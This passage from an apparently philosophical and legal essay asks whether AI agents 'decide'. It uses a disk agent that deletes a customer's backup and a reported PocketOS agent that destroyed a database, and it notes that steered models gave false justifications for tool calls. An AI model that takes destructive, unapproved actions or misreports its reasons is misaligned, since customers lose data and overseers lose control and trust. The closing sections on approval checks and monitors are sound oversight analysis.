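The requirement about meaning resembles Adams and Aizawa's demand for non-derived content. Keshet states it in terms of intentionality, the philosophical term for a thought's being about something. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is only broken, because its intentionality is derived from the people who read it. Keshet holds that the intentionality of a model's text is derived too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that the text has no literal meaning, because literal meaning requires certain intentions that a model can't plausibly have.

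A model's internal states may have meaning without an interpreter, even if its text does not. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that these states represent the world. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which has an internal record of the board. Probes misread only 1.7 per cent of the squares in this record. Training produced the record before any researcher looked for it, and the model used it to choose moves, so its connection with the board doesn't seem to depend on an interpreter.

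Keshet could answer that the record still means nothing to the model. It is hard to say what evidence would settle that. Keshet replies to functionalists that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, including how they affect one another. Block's lookup table could match a person's replies without any of that inner organisation. Keshet's reply therefore works against behaviourists but not against most functionalists.

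Derived intentionality, or meaning that comes from elsewhere, can also guide an action. Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models get their intentionality from the texts they learned from, but also point out that a model's written reasoning shapes its later outputs. A "do not delete" note has only derived intentionality, but it can still determine whether a backup is deleted.

Keshet's case is stronger on ownership. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another that breaking one is fine, and it cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. An agent with a memory may do somewhat better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents that keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files, which the language model consults when it chooses an action, so an earlier plan can constrain later behaviour.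 Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn against assuming that this makes them normal agents with coherent goals, because they inherit the unpredictability of their language models. The PocketOS agent's confession reads like an acceptance of responsibility, but the agent's next run would have started without it unless somebody had saved it.

If Keshet is right about ownership, nobody should blame the model for deleting the backup, but the model may still have decided to delete it. A three-year-old who chooses the red cup over the blue one has made a decision, although she is too young to be responsible for much.

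### Norms that come from outside

Another objection accepts that a model may rank its options but denies that the ranking is its own:

1. A system decides only if it ranks its options by norms of its own.
2. Norms are a system's own only if they arise from its activity of sustaining itself.
3. A language model does not sustain itself.
4. So a language model does not decide.

The second and third premises draw on Barandiaran and Almendros, although their conclusion is about autonomous agency, not every use of "decide". They require an agent to have individuality, meaning that it produces or at least sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings. This process must give the agent its norms, and the agent must be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all these conditions. It builds its own membrane and metabolism, which make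 sugar good for it and poisons bad, and it moves accordingly. When a nurse takes care of a hospital patient's needs, the patient isn't acting, even though the result suits the patient's norms.

They conclude that ChatGPT lacks individuality, because people build it and keep it running. It also lacks norms of its own, because an external measure of error drove its training and performing badly doesn't threaten its existence. It is only partly the source of its interactions, since it responds only when prompted. But they accept that the loops and tools that turn a language model into an agent give the model more of the initiative. Some of their evidence is out of date. They say that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it, but reasoning models now often recheck their work unprompted, even if some of this rechecking happens after the model has settled on an answer.

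The first premise looks false as it stands. A judge who sentences someone under a statute she would have voted against ranks the options by the legislature's norm, yet she is clearly making a decision. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that she applies the statute for reasons of her own. On their account, the goal of any task belongs to a wider network of interests and plans, which ultimately rests on preserving a person's identity. The disk agent's instruction to free space belongs to no such network. This difference is real, but it concerns why the judge takes part in the task at all, and the working definition requires only that some standard ranks the options.

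Bechtel and Bich's definition also requires only a norm that a system can embody in its structure. They introduce self-maintenance separately, to explain why the norm is real and not just a theorist's interpretation. It is reasonable to want such an explanation. The shape of a valley favours some routes for a river over others, but a river that takes another route hasn't got anything wrong. Self-maintenance can explain why a bacterium, unlike a river, can get something wrong, and training may be able to explain this for a language model.

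On one family of theories, a state represents something only if a selective process, such as evolution, gave it that role. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process. If developers reward an agent for asking before it does anything irreversible, training strengthens whatever parts of the model lower the score of a delete command when the deletion can't be undone. Those parts are there because they have that effect. If they fail to respond to the backup, they have malfunctioned, however an onlooker describes them. The connection through which attractant inhibits CheA in *E. coli* has its role for a similar reason.

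Barandiaran and Almendros object that the measure of error used in training is "completely extrinsic" to the model's operation. But natural selection is extrinsic to a bacterium's operation too, since no bacterium calculates its own fitness. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system pursues goals set for it by a programmer or, metaphorically, by mother nature. They reserve "agent" for systems that develop further goals from what they learn, such as a capuchin monkey that learns from its peers that it can get food by cracking things open with a stone.

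Someone who thinks deciding requires self-maintenance can still object that a bacterium that steers badly may starve, while a model that deletes the wrong directory carries on as before. That is a good reason to doubt that the model has anything at stake, but a weaker reason to deny that it ranks its options. A woman on a ventilator and a feeding tube depends on machines to stay alive, and she can still decide to refuse further treatment. Barandiaran and Almendros can accommodate her, because they allow norms to come from a self-sustaining network of habits as well as from a metabolism. But if habits are enough, the self-maintenance condition doesn't obviously exclude every machine. An agent that writes notes, acts on them and revises them has at least a weak version of such a network, though anyone with access to the files can erase it.

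### Conscious deliberation

Rehak gives a list of what agency implies. The list includes an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and "a moment of conscious decision". The last item suggests a short argument:

1. A decision requires conscious deliberation.
2. Language models do not deliberate consciously.
3. So language models do not decide.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could be conscious, but the premise that deciding requires consciousness is doubtful even for people. A driver who sees a traffic light turn amber brakes or carries on according to her speed and distance from the light, often without consciously weighing the two. Psychologists treat a quick key press in a matching task as a decision. Even Mele's strict definition of deciding as actively forming an intention doesn't mention consciousness. If Wu is right that a decision may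 be just the automatic end point of deliberation, conscious thought can come before a decision without being part of it.

The driver is a better example than Libet's because her speed and distance affect what she does. Libet claimed that the brain "decides" before a person is aware of it, but later researchers modelled that event as fluctuating activity crossing a threshold. If the fluctuations carry no information about the options, the brain selects one without evaluating them.

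A critic might reply that all these unconscious decisions belong to people who are conscious and could have deliberated. The premise then becomes that only conscious beings decide, which would probably exclude bacteria and plants, and perhaps bee swarms. It would also need more support than the fact that human deciders are conscious. A sleepwalker who steers around a table on the way to the door seems to use information to select a path, yet List points out that judges don't attribute the harm a sleepwalker causes to her free will. Consciousness seems to matter more for blame than for selection. The participants in Nahmias and colleagues' second study likewise tied consciousness to free will more than to reasoning.

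These objections rule out at most some senses of "decision", and all of them leave the working definition intact. Keshet's requirements, if they are sound, rule out decisions for which the model itself is morally responsible. A requirement of consciousness may do so too. The appeal to self-maintenance rules out decisions that a model makes on its own behalf, by norms that matter to it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) draws a related distinction between moral and legal agency, with the corporation as the standard example of something that acts in law without being a human individual. To defeat every sense of "decision", an objection would have to show that the model, like Block's lookup table, contains nothing that uses information to rank options.

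### Free will without mystery

List argues that some AI systems may have free will, a much stronger claim than the working definition requires. On List's account, a system has free will if it acts on states such as beliefs and desires, it has alternative courses of action, and those states make the difference to what it does. Its evaluation of the options can be anything from "slow and deliberative to fast and instinctive". To find out whether a system qualifies, we ask whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as meeting these conditions. List allows that a good explanation can be evidence of a real capacity, rather than just as-if attribution, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

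The condition about alternatives seems to exclude a model run with greedy decoding, since its exact state, including every token of the prompt, determines what it does next. List answers that possibility depends on the level of description. A description such as "an agent with a full disk and an old backup" fits many exact states. If the model would delete in some of those states and ask in others, both actions are possible given the description, even though each exact state allows only one.

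This works, but it also applies to a roulette wheel, which has many possible outcomes given any description that people can use, even though a physicist could treat the ball's path as deterministic. List excludes such cases by requiring that the best explanation treat the system as an agent with goals, and so relies mainly on that condition to distinguish systems that make decisions from those that don't.

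The condition about control is easier to test. For a belief or goal to make the difference to an action, the system must not perform the action without that state, and must perform it whenever it has that state in similar circumstances. The steering experiments of Esakkiraja and colleagues come close to testing the first part. Steering the models away from tool calls stopped some of the calls, but GLM still made most of its calls on one benchmark. Khan and colleagues found that models are sensitive to wording, which counts against the second part because rewording a question barely changes the circumstances. On this evidence, language models have some of the control that List describes, but less than an ordinary adult has.

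Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious than List. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations but leave open whether they have beliefs, desires and intentions. To have these, a model would also need stable dispositions to act, and outputs consistent enough that pursuing goals best explains them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. Deciding in Mele's strict sense requires forming an intention, which a system that can't have intentions can't do. A model with representations but no intentions would still meet the working definition if it used those representations to rank its options.

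### Goals that aren't desires

Patrick Butlin's *The agency in language agents* addresses the sampling worry. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Butlin grants that language agents aren't obviously agents, because they select outputs by querying language models. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides about the paper, Butlin's test is whether sensitivity to instrumental value can explain a system's outputs. A system has this sensitivity if it changes itself in response to information about its goals, in ways that make it more likely to reach them through a series of interactions. An image classifier doesn't qualify, because it only learns which output goes with which input. Neither does a program whose useful behaviour comes entirely from what its designer knew.

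When Butlin applies the test, a chatbot trained only to predict text is a borderline case. One also trained with rewards based on human feedback passes with a reservation, because that training rewards single replies and not whole conversations. Butlin also counts 25 characters in a simulated town as agents. Park and colleagues ran each character with a language model and gave it stored goals and memories. One character, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and coordinated the event. Butlin's clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to do better.

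Desire requires more than passing this test. Butlin uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man in a state that makes him turn on any radio he comes across, although he sees no value in doing so. His behaviour serves a goal, but he seems to have no reason to turn on radios. According to the slides, Butlin thinks real desires must also form through processes that tend to make them coherent, such as giving up a desire that keeps being frustrated. The simulated townspeople lack such processes, because designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

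A desire must also feed into practical reasoning, which means that the system must select actions according to whether they serve the objective. Whether a language model does this depends on what it learned in training. It may have learned to respond to a stated goal with actions that serve that goal, or only to imitate text in which people pursue goals. Both would produce much the same commands in an ordinary job. The devaluation test could help tell them apart, because an agent that keeps deleting logs after learning that disk space is free and unlimited isn't choosing deletion for its outcome.

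## Whose decision it was and who answers for it

When a customer says that the agent decided to delete the backup, "the agent" could mean the model, one run of the model, the program around it, a team of agents, the company that deployed the system, or the company that trained the model. Only the companies can compensate the customer.

### Six things "it" could mean

The model is a fixed set of numbers that may be in use for thousands of other people at the same moment. A run is one job, with this server's file list and this user's instructions in its input, and it ends when the job does. "The model decided" is usually too broad, because most runs of the same model never come across this backup, and some that did might ask first. The run is a better candidate because it had the information about this folder. As with the bee swarm, the decision belongs to the level at which the alternatives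 are compared, and if anything compared deleting with asking, it was probably the run.

When an AI system deletes a folder without asking the user, someone else may have made the choice not to ask. If the company's standing instruction is to delete the largest folder that nobody has opened for 90 days, and never to ask, then the company chose between deleting and asking before the job began, and the system only worked out which folder fit. If the surrounding program has no way to ask the user a question, whoever wrote it removed that option, perhaps without thinking about it.

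An evaluator can partly separate these cases by changing one component at a time. She could put the same model in a program that lets it ask questions, put a different model in the original program, or remove the standing instruction. If one of these changes reliably makes the system ask instead of deleting, that is some evidence that the choice was made in the component she changed. This is only a rough guide, since an emptier disk would also have saved the backup, even though the disk didn't make the decision.

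Decisions are harder to attribute in teams of agents. Suppose one agent labels folders as active or stale, another sorts the stale ones by size, and a third deletes from the top of the list until there is enough space. A group can compare options that no member compares, as a bee swarm does with nest sites, but nothing in this team compares deleting with asking. The team decided something, because it selected the largest stale folder, but neither the team nor any agent in it decided to delete the backup instead of asking.

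### Decisions made in advance

A decision can also belong to someone who was absent when it took effect. Suppose the company replaces its agent with a short program and a lookup table. The table's entry is "delete" for temporary files and for logs older than 90 days, and "ask" for customer backups. The administrator who filled in the table weighed deleting against asking for each kind of folder, so the program has nothing left to weigh. If she had entered "delete" for customer backups, each lost backup would be the result of her decision, even if she was on holiday at the time.

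The program could also misclassify a backup as an old log and delete it. In that case, neither the administrator nor the program decided to delete a backup. The customer needs to know who tested the part of the program that classifies folders.

Nobody fills in a table for a language model. Its developer may have rewarded it for asking before doing anything irreversible, and can be said to have chosen that general policy. But no one at the developer considered this backup, or even this kind of server. The developer therefore has a weaker claim to have made this particular decision than the administrator has to have made hers, although it may have just as much to answer for.

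### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Well before there were language model agents, the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on whether a computer-generated letter from the tax office contained a decision, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office put his debt at 1,156,787.72 Australian dollars, including about $335,000 of interest, and his accountant asked it to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

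Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included interest. This was only about $17,000 more than the tax alone. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The office then told him he still owed the interest.

All three judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but they disagreed about whether the office had made a decision. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority, held that a decision to waive the interest required "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much. The office had therefore made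 no decision in 2014 and was free to make one later.

The majority took these two requirements from a 1999 refugee case about whether a tribunal member had made his conclusion final. Nobody in that case doubted that he had made up his mind. Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought it a poor precedent for a case about the mental process itself. He preferred to ask whether the officer had acted within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. In his view, Celantano was in the same position as an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake, and signs it without checking.

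Kerr also cited a case in which two organisers each wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. By granting one application, the local council decided to refuse the other, whether or not anyone had thought about refusing it. Kerr wrote that the idea that a decision needs a human mental process was perhaps "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

The majority applied a mechanistic criterion and Kerr a largely behavioural one. The majority seem to be right about the facts under the working definition, because Celantano never weighed waiving the interest against charging it, and the template only put numbers into standard text. But that doesn't settle who should bear the loss when a public authority sends out something that looks exactly like a decision, which was Kerr's main concern.

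Pintarich bore the loss. The office waived part of the interest in 2016, but he remained liable for the rest, and the court ordered him to pay the costs of the appeal. Kerr pointed out that the bank might have lost too, since it had lent money because of the letter. The majority accepted that people might see the outcome as unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often.

Pintarich may have had a better argument. On appeal, he tried to claim that the letter had created a contract, or that the office could not go back on a statement he had relied on. The court refused to consider either claim because he had not raised it at trial. So the case establishes only that he couldn't get a remedy by arguing that the office had already decided. It leaves open whether someone in his position could get one on other grounds. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal,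 as Huggins (2018) reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*. Huggins doubts that such cases will stay rare, and cites a 2017 count of 29 legal provisions, across 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions for officials.

### What Australia has done since

If a decision requires a mental process, a program working alone can't make one unless a statute provides otherwise. Since 2001, an Australian social security law has allowed the head of a department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counts 46 instances of legislation with such provisions.

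The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is for agencies seeking a new provision of this type, requires the law to nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. Usually, the law provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" that person. The note also allows the nominee to be an agency with its own legal personality, although such an agency is not a natural person. The provision gives people an official whose decision they can challenge, without implying that a minister thought about the case or that a computer has a mind.

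A recent law comes closer to the problem in Pintarich. The National Disability Insurance Scheme, or NDIS, funds support for Australians with disabilities. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes provisions that let the chief executive of the agency running the scheme arrange for computer programs to act, even where the law calls for discretion, an evaluative judgement or "a state of mind". The law treats the program's action, for all purposes, as the chief executive's own. The NDIS (2026) has announced that Parliament passed the laws. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists amendments moved in the Senate on 18 August, so the enacted wording may differ in places from the provisions described here.

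A program that forms a state of mind may be doing something simple. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that the claim meets certain requirements, such as arriving on time. Being satisfied is a state of mind, but a program can check a date. For every judgement of this kind, the chief executive must set out a procedure in advance. In the memorandum's example, the outcome is always "yes" in circumstances A to D and always "no" in E to H, and any other case goes to a human.

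This arrangement is like the administrator's table. The chief executive must be satisfied that each entry matches how the chief executive could decide such a case, and that a program can tell objectively which entry applies. The claim that the outcome is the chief executive's decision is therefore partly true, since somebody weighed that type of case beforehand. A language model that assessed each application afresh would apparently not qualify, because nobody would have fixed its outcomes in advance.

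It is less certain that the chief executive can answer for all these outcomes, because the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. In a submission on the original bill, Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, said that, to their knowledge, explicitly automating discretionary decisions was unprecedented in Australian law. They objected that only the chief executive could replace a program's wrong result with a better one, and that nothing required the chief executive to consider a request to do so. The department answers that people keep whatever rights of review they would have had if a human had decided, but those rights don't give the chief executive time to look at each decision.

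Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions in September 2026, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to create one. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) takes up a recommendation from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme that the commission found unlawful. The government had already included a framework for its own agencies among its AI safety priorities in July, according to Pollock (2026), *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty under the Privacy Act will require both agencies and businesses to disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in certain automated decisions, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026).

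### When a score counts as a decision

Under European data protection law, a decision doesn't have to involve a mental process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and its clients made the actual decisions.

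The regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender had made a decision, the woman would have nobody to ask for this information. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain anything, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that two of the three conditions in Article 22 were not in dispute, because SCHUFA computed its scores automatically and a refusal of credit is a significant effect. It was less clear whether a score was a decision. The Court of Justice ruled in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* that a score is a decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

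On this approach, whether a calculation is a decision depends on what someone else does with it. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants who score below a cutoff, while another treats the score as one factor among ten and accepts half of such applicants. The same score is a decision about the first bank's applicants but probably not about the second's. This would be odd in biology, where nobody would say that a neuron's activity became a decision because of how an observer used it. It makes more sense as a way to allocate duties, because it puts the duty to explain on the company that can explain.

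A similar dispute has arisen over the NDIS. Brennan and colleagues describe a plan under which staff would assess people's needs with a computer-based tool and could not change the support plans it generated. In a fact sheet from January 2026, the government called the assessment "an input into the decision to approve a plan", which would mean nobody could appeal against it separately. Under the Court of Justice's reasoning, an input counts as the decision if it nearly always determines the outcome.

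### Blaming the software in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which was contrary to the airline's policy. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It reasoned that a company is responsible for what is on its website, whether it comes from a person, a fixed page or a chatbot. It found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't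 bind other courts.

The software's role does matter in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, was rejected every time, and suffered discrimination on grounds including age and race. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed his claim to go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which in law means someone who acts for another. Mobley alleges that the software took part in the decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote.

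This theory would have been much weaker if Workday's software had been a table that each employer filled in. An allegation that software takes part in decisions can therefore make its developer answerable, as well as the company that uses it. In May 2025 the judge also gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling settled whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

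Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section rules out this defence without denying that an AI system can act autonomously or make decisions.

The section does not make the defendant liable for everything the system does. The plaintiff still needs a valid claim, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another person or entity was partly at fault. Suppose a customer loses a backup worth $100,000 and sues the company that ran the disk agent. If a court finds the company 90 per cent at fault and the customer 10 per cent, for keeping no other copy, the customer would normally recover $90,000. If the company could assign half the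 fault to the agent, the customer might recover much less, because the agent has no money. The section appears to prevent this, because it allows evidence only about the fault of a "person or entity".

A company that can't plead that its agent acted autonomously may revive part of that argument by pleading that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, since much of the evidence for the two claims would be the same. Each published accident weakens this defence. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a company would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a coding agent destroying data.

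### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks that learning machines create a deeper problem, in which nobody is responsible for the harm at all. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict all its behaviour, because it follows rules that it learned and nobody wrote.
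3. So there are things the machine does for which neither its makers nor its users are responsible.

The conclusion that nobody at all is responsible also requires the premise that the machine isn't. Keshet's claim that language models can't bear commitments would support that premise.

Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while in use. Developers normally freeze a language model's parameters before release, but the second premise still seems true of such a model, because nobody can test it on every prompt and sampling can produce different actions from the same prompt.

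The first premise is the weak one. A woman who lets her dog run loose among sheep can't predict which sheep it will chase, or whether it will chase any, but she is responsible if it kills one. To be responsible, she only needed to foresee the kind of harm and have a way to prevent it, such as a lead. Similarly, a company that gives an agent permission to delete files can foresee that the agent may delete the wrong ones, and can withhold the permission. Railway's delay on deletions gave its customers some control without making any agent more predictable.

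A defender of Matthias could accept that the company is responsible for taking a risk but deny that this makes it responsible for deleting the backup. If the company had tested the agent thoroughly, kept copies elsewhere and required approval for every delete command, and the agent still destroyed the data in a way no expert had thought of, it would be unfair to blame the company and pointless to blame the agent.

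There does seem to be a gap in blame here, but such gaps also arise without machines that learn or decide. When a careful driver has an unexpected stroke and hits a parked car, nobody is to blame either, and the parked car's owner still needs money for repairs. A legislature can deal with this through insurance, or through strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault. The argument would be more worrying if such gaps were common. In the PocketOS case there were several people to question, including those who gave the agent access and those who let a single call delete a database.

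In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow drew a stricter conclusion about autonomous weapons, arguing that it is unethical to use them if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Compensation is a poor answer to that argument because a payment doesn't satisfy people who want someone to answer for a killing, though it is a much better remedy for a lost backup.

Unpredictability can't be the whole source of the gap. Nobody can predict which directory the random maintenance script will delete, yet everyone would blame whoever installed it. An agent seems different because its choice appears to come between the installer's act and the harm. Negligence law treats some human choices this way. If someone leaves a ladder out and a burglar uses it, the burglar's deliberate act may relieve the owner of liability. The responsibility gap gets much of its appeal from treating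 the agent like a burglar who can't be held liable.

### Cause, liability and blame

People who ask who was responsible for a deletion may want a causal explanation, someone to pay, or someone to blame. Whether the agent made the decision matters more for some of these purposes than for others.

Whether the agent decided to delete the folder matters most to the causal explanation. If the agent knew that the folder was a customer's only backup and ranked free space above it, the developer or the company needs to change how the agent ranks its options. If the agent thought the folder was temporary, it needs better information. If deleting and asking were almost equally likely and sampling picked deletion, the company should find out why they were so close. In each case, an engineer needs the details of the process, because knowing only that the agent decided wouldn't tell her what to fix.

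Legal liability depends much less on whether the AI system made a decision. Moffatt would also have won if the mistake had been on a web page. In Pintarich, the missing mental process was a human's, and nobody asked whether the template had decided anything. The Workday case is a partial exception, because the developer's liability may depend on whether its software took part in choosing. Even there, the relevant facts are what the employers delegated and what the software did with the applications, so the judge didn't need to settle whether software has a mind.

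Moral blame for the agent is a separate question from moral blame for the people around it. An agent that meets the working definition still may not be a fit target for blame, for the reasons that Keshet and others give. The people's blame depends on what they knew, what they could have done and what they owed the customer. Evidence about how the agent decides can indirectly affect their blame. An administrator who has seen the agent ask before every risky deletion in a thousand realistic tests has a better excuse for trusting it than one who has never tested it. But the excuse comes from the agent's record, and she would have the same excuse if a simple rule had produced that record.

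So the company can't avoid responsibility by proving that the agent made the decision. A restaurant may be responsible for a waiter who decides to serve spoiled fish, although nobody doubts that the waiter can decide. Companies are also responsible for faulty brakes, which can't decide anything. Since a company can be responsible either way, a customer can't win just by proving that the agent didn't decide.

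### How the phrase can shift blame

One worry is that saying an AI "decided" may influence people before anyone examines the law or the facts. "The agent decided to delete the database" doesn't mention any company. Both businesses in the PocketOS story said the AI "decided", and each had something to gain from that wording, since PocketOS was using the agent and Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. Still, the wording didn't stop Crane from criticising the other companies, and Railway changed its system. Evidently, people can say that an AI decided to do something and still ask why somebody let it.

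Companies and agencies can also shift blame by denying that their software makes decisions, as SCHUFA did when it said that its clients made them. According to Brennan and colleagues, a spokesperson for the NDIS agency said that its new assessment tool was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. Brennan and colleagues reply that human involvement makes a process less automated only if the human has real power over the outcome. They also describe an aged-care tool whose results human assessors had to accept. An applicant will naturally blame the assessor for a bad result, though the assessor couldn't have changed it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

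In experiments reported in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people who attributed more of a human-like mind to an AI system blamed it more for wrongdoing. Saying that an AI "decided" something may encourage people to see it as having such a mind. But people can blame an AI more without blaming its owner any less.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. The user of the disk agent could similarly get most of the blame for approving a deletion that the agent should never have proposed.

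Neither result isolates the effect of the word "decided". A direct test would give two groups the same account of the deleted backup, with "the agent decided to delete it" in one version and "the company's software deleted it" in the other. Researchers would then ask each group how much the company should pay. If the amounts were the same, the wording would matter less than its critics fear, at least for compensation. A third version could begin "the company let its software delete customers' files without approval". This would include the company's choice, which the other two versions omit.

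## What the attribution changes in the design of oversight

Many industrial presses have an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the guard. It protects the operator's hands whether the press would have closed because of a worn valve, a programming mistake or a colleague's foot on the pedal. Similarly, an approval step can stop an AI agent from deleting a customer's backup, whatever led the agent to attempt it. This is the main reason to think people can design oversight without knowing whether agents decide anything.

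### The case that nothing changes

The value of an approval step depends on how often the agent issues a harmful command, how much damage the command would do, how often a reviewer would catch it, and what the review costs. Suppose one in 2,000 of the disk agent's delete commands would destroy data worth $100,000, an expected loss of $50 per command. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the harmful commands saves an average of $40 per command, well above the $5 of staff time each review takes. This calculation is the same whether the harmful commands come from mistyped folder names or from a ranking that puts free space above backups.

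Based on the same figures, the check seems best reserved for irreversible steps. A reviewer who also has to approve every file listing will probably stop reading closely. If she then catches only 5 per cent of harmful commands, her review saves an average of $2.50 per command but still costs $5.

The UK's AI Security Institute also treats decisions and faults alike. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can work out, from the evidence they have, what a system is doing and whether it is working properly. Its targets for monitoring include plain mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures, one of which is the company's ability to oversee and intervene in the actions AI agents take on its systems. Neither document requires an overseer to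 establish first that an action was a decision.

This is a convincing argument for having a check, but it doesn't settle where in the job the check should go, what the reviewer should see, or which records the company should keep.

### Before and after the agent settles

A reviewer can stop a deletion by giving the agent information that changes which option it favours, or by blocking the command. The commitment experiments suggest that providing information works less reliably as a model settles on an option, although a single added sentence could still change many nearly settled choices. A block in the surrounding program works equally well at any time before the command runs.

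When the agent settles on an option also affects how much an early check can achieve. Suppose the agent would delete a backup in 30 of 1,000 jobs, and a monitor can tell halfway through each job which option the agent favours. If the agent settles late, it might favour deletion at the halfway point in 100 jobs, but delete a backup in only 20 of those and in 10 of the other 900. Stopping every job the monitor flags would then interrupt 100 jobs, prevent 20 deletions and miss 10. If the agent settles early, the monitor might flag 30 jobs and catch 29 of the deletions, with half the work still to go. In both cases, a check on the delete command would interrupt 30 jobs and catch all 30 deletions.

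So the safest place for a check is at the deletion command, and adding an earlier one helps only if the agent tends to settle early. Timing also affects which records are most useful. If the agent settled on deletion while reading a file list ten steps before the command, that list and the instructions it had then probably explain more than whatever it wrote just before deleting.

Deciding when to check a process doesn't require attributing a decision to it. Car factories put inspections where faults arise, though nobody thinks a weld decides anything, and even a coin toss has a moment when the outcome becomes fixed. But information about the options, such as the fact that the customer has no other copy, won't change how a coin lands. Giving an agent better information is worthwhile only if the agent's selection depends on such information.

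### Approval before the deletion

Approval keeps most of its value whether or not the agent decided, because the program holds the command for review either way. But the request may differ in how easily it misleads the reviewer. A script with a faulty folder name produces a request to delete something odd, with no reason attached, while a language model can supply a reason. Models that researchers steered into calling a tool often produced false claims to justify the call. The approval screen should show facts collected by an ordinary program, such as the folder's exact location, when someone last changed it and whether another copy exists, with the agent's summary underneath.

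The approval should also cover only one exact command. A user who agrees at the start to "remove old files" hasn't agreed to delete a backup that the agent finds twenty minutes later.

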